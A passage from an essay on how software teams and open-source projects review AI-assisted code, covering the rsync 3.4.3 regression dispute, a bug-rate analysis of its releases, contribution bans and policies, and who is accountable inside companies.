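Pennarun also doubts that extra layers of checking work as well as expected. Two checks that each catch 90% of defects should together miss one in 100. But the first checker may relax because there is a second, and the second may assume that the first was thorough. If each then catches only 70%, together they miss nine in 100, compared with ten for a single 90% check. The 70% figure is only illustrative, but Pennarun also describes what happened at real carmakers. Toyota removed its separate inspection stage and gave every worker a button to stop the production line. American carmakers installed the buttons too, but workers didn't press them because they were afraid of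 losing their jobs.

Pennarun says that a team has to put something better in place before it drops a review, and mocks the idea of simply stopping reviews.

Sometimes a project already has tests that can replace reading the code. Several developers have used agents to build programs in Python, JavaScript and Swift that read HTML, the language of web pages. An existing collection of tests, html5lib-tests, defined the correct output (Willison). The port of Bun also depended on its old tests. Most companies have teams working together, old systems to fit in with and existing customers. Mulvany (2025) notes in *Two examples of vibe engineering* that two successful agent-built projects had none of these.

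CodeRabbit has customers and still releases most of its low-risk changes without human review. In the LeadDev survey, only 11% of developers said they mostly check that AI-generated code runs and passes its tests, while 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail.

The main objection is that a test only covers what someone thought to test. This limitation contributed to rsync's problems in May 2026, even though its maintainer was adding tests at the time.

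### The rsync dispute

Rsync copies files between computers and keeps the copies up to date. Many people use it for backups, and it had changed little for years. Version 3.4.3, released on 20 May 2026, fixed six security vulnerabilities but broke some users' backups. Users then noticed that the maintainer, Andrew Tridgell, had been working with Claude. On 30 May, someone opened a GitHub issue with an obscene title asking the project not to "vibe" its way into ruining the software. The issue contained no bug report but drew at least 329 comments, including threats (Purslane (2026), in *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*).

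The critics had serious arguments too. The technology site OSnews counted 16,000 lines added and 6,000 removed within a few weeks, in a program of about 65,000 lines, and considered this reckless for software that people regarded as finished. On the forum Hacker News, mort96 pointed out that Claude had rewritten all the tests in Python and that the project had deleted the old ones. The project had so lost the kind of check that the port of Bun relied on. Another commenter, amluto, said that people trust rsync because of what Tridgell knows, and that a model doesn't have that knowledge.

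Tridgell replied that AI had caused the work, because people were using it to find security problems and reporting them faster than one retired volunteer could handle. According to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code*, Tridgell had designed the new test suite before asking Claude to do the "grunt work", had Codex and Gemini cross-check it, and had "reviewed every part of it" himself. The broken backups involved valid but uncommon settings that neither the tests nor Tridgell's manual checks had covered.

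If this account is right, the new test suite wasn't vibe coding in Willison's sense, because an engineer with 40 years of experience had reviewed it. Many critics used the term for any code Claude had helped write. Some would probably have objected whatever the label, because their complaint was about the amount of change.

Purslane counted the bugs reported per ten commits in each release since version 2.4.6 to check whether the releases made with Claude were worse. The table below combines versions 3.4.0 and 3.4.1, which came out a day apart.

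| Release | Commits | Commits with Claude | Bugs | Bugs per 10 commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4.0 and 3.4.1 | 69 | 0 | 108 | 15.7 |
| 3.4.2 | 50 | 9 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3.4.3 | 34 | 28 | 23 | 6.8 |
| Median of the 35 releases before 3.4.2 | | | | 1.7 |

Purslane concluded that the two releases were normal, because their average of 3.8 was about half the historical average of 7.6. But version 3.4.1 inflates that historical average. Purslane assigned it 102 bugs and only nine commits, which gave it a rate of 113. In logicprog's discussion, *Did Claude increase bugs in rsync?*, a commenter objected that most of those bugs probably came from 3.4.0 and that people reported them after 3.4.1 had replaced it. Without 3.4.1, the historical average falls to about 4.5, which is below the rate for 3.4.3. That rate is also about four times the median, although nine earlier releases had higher rates.

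Purslane counted the bugs within weeks of the release, while older versions had years to collect reports, so the count for 3.4.3 may be too low. But angry users were looking unusually hard for bugs in 3.4.3, which may have raised the count. The analysis is good evidence that rsync had bad releases before Claude, but only weak evidence about whether Claude made this one worse. A better test would trace each of the 23 bugs to the commit that caused it and check who or what wrote that commit.

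Version 3.4.4 soon fixed the regressions, and Tridgell set up a group of volunteers to test the next major release (*rsync 3.4.4 released with regression fixes*). The notes for a later release list six people who joined to sort reports, write tests and review changes (rsync). But Debian, which packages rsync for its version of Linux, reported in a notice that version 3.5.0 broke another feature.

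The critics and Tridgell could probably have agreed that the project needed more people. In a post on the kernel developers' social network, K. Ryabitsev sided with Tridgell on AI but worried that the industry was coming to depend on code "we don't have the bandwidth to fully own and understand" (Ryabitsev-Prime).

### Rules for outside contributors

Open-source projects have this problem more than companies do, because strangers can send them code. The writer Nadia Eghbal calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more work than it is worth to the project (Willison). Agents make such contributions much more common. Someone can produce a 2,000-line change over lunch, and the maintainer may need a day to find out that it's useless.

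Some projects now limit who can contribute. In February 2026, GitHub added settings that let maintainers accept pull requests only from existing collaborators or temporarily restrict activity. The terminal program Ghostty began taking contributions by invitation. Curl had a similar purpose when it stopped paying for vulnerability reports, which removed the reward for sending in a guess.

These limits reduce the number of bad submissions, but Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that they don't solve the problem of trust. In two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from accounts that projects already trusted. A rule that admits only trusted people would not have stopped either attack. Requiring invitations also makes it harder for beginners to get the practice that used to turn them into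 maintainers.

Other projects ban AI-written contributions altogether. In November 2026, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with such bans, including the browser engine Servo and the photo manager Immich. The search engine Meilisearch bans AI-written code, comments and documentation from outsiders. The stb libraries also reject bug reports that anyone has analysed with AI.

Maintainers who ban AI contributions can't reliably tell who used AI, and they may turn away good work. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. Early AI fixes that people made in their own copies of the library hid symptoms and weren't worth merging. Fixes from the past year have mostly been "in the right ballpark" (de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*). De Icaza is still annoyed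 by contributors who paste a reviewer's comments into a chatbot and paste back whatever comes out.

Bans can also exclude the wrong people. When Reddit's open-source forum barred AI projects in October 2026, it added rules that shut out solo maintainers and people who don't speak English (Zorz, 2026, *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*).

Smith (2026), in *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem*, contrasts the subreddit's ban with the Linux kernel project's approach. The project accepts AI-assisted patches and asks contributors to name the tool they used. But only a person can add the "Signed-off-by" line that every patch needs, which certifies that the signer has the right to submit the code. The signer must review whatever the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it.

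AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (September 2026), a ready-made policy, also puts the duty on the contributor. It rejects any code the contributor can't explain line by line, and any fix for a problem they haven't reproduced. Unlike Linux's policy, it forbids notes about AI tools, on the principle that people's choice of tools is private. Linux's approach seems more useful for finding out later whether AI-assisted changes cause more bugs, which is what people wanted to know about rsync.

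Requiring an explanation is a better filter than asking whether someone used AI, because a maintainer can test the explanation with a question or two. But a contributor can also get the explanation from a chatbot.

### Rules inside companies and who answers for the code

Companies know who their contributors are, but many haven't decided what those people must check. In the LeadDev survey, only 14% of respondents said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% said their organisation applied its guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team decided for itself (Kerner).

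Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey follow a rule that risky changes need an extra human review. Harjot Gill of CodeRabbit recommends that an engineer who owns the area approve any change to payments, access rights, database structure or the interfaces that several teams share, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This is more precise than requiring a senior engineer's approval for all AI-written code. A senior engineer may not know how the clinic stores its prices, and if every change needs a senior engineer's approval, changes pile up waiting for it.

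LeadDev also asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The person who requested the change was chosen by 48% of respondents, and the person who approved it by 14%. More than a third chose neither. If a team hasn't discussed this, its members may not discover that they disagree until something breaks.

Blaming the person who made the request is simple, and Lovable did much the same with its customers. But that person may not understand the code, which worried 46% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey.

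Ronacher considers whether responsibility could move up to the company, as it did in the textile industry. Once factories took over from individual weavers, nobody blamed a weaver for a bad piece of cloth, and the factory replaced it. This could work for software errors that a company can repair or refund, such as a wrong cancellation fee. It works badly for the clinic's appointments page, because nobody can restore Anna's privacy once it is lost.

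Before a change like that one goes live, the clinic needs a named person who has agreed to answer for the code. That person needs enough time to understand it and the authority to refuse it. The workers in American car factories had a button that stopped the line, but they were afraid to use it. Developers may be similarly afraid to reject an agent's work if their company has asked everyone to double the number of changes they merge, as the company studied by He and colleagues did.
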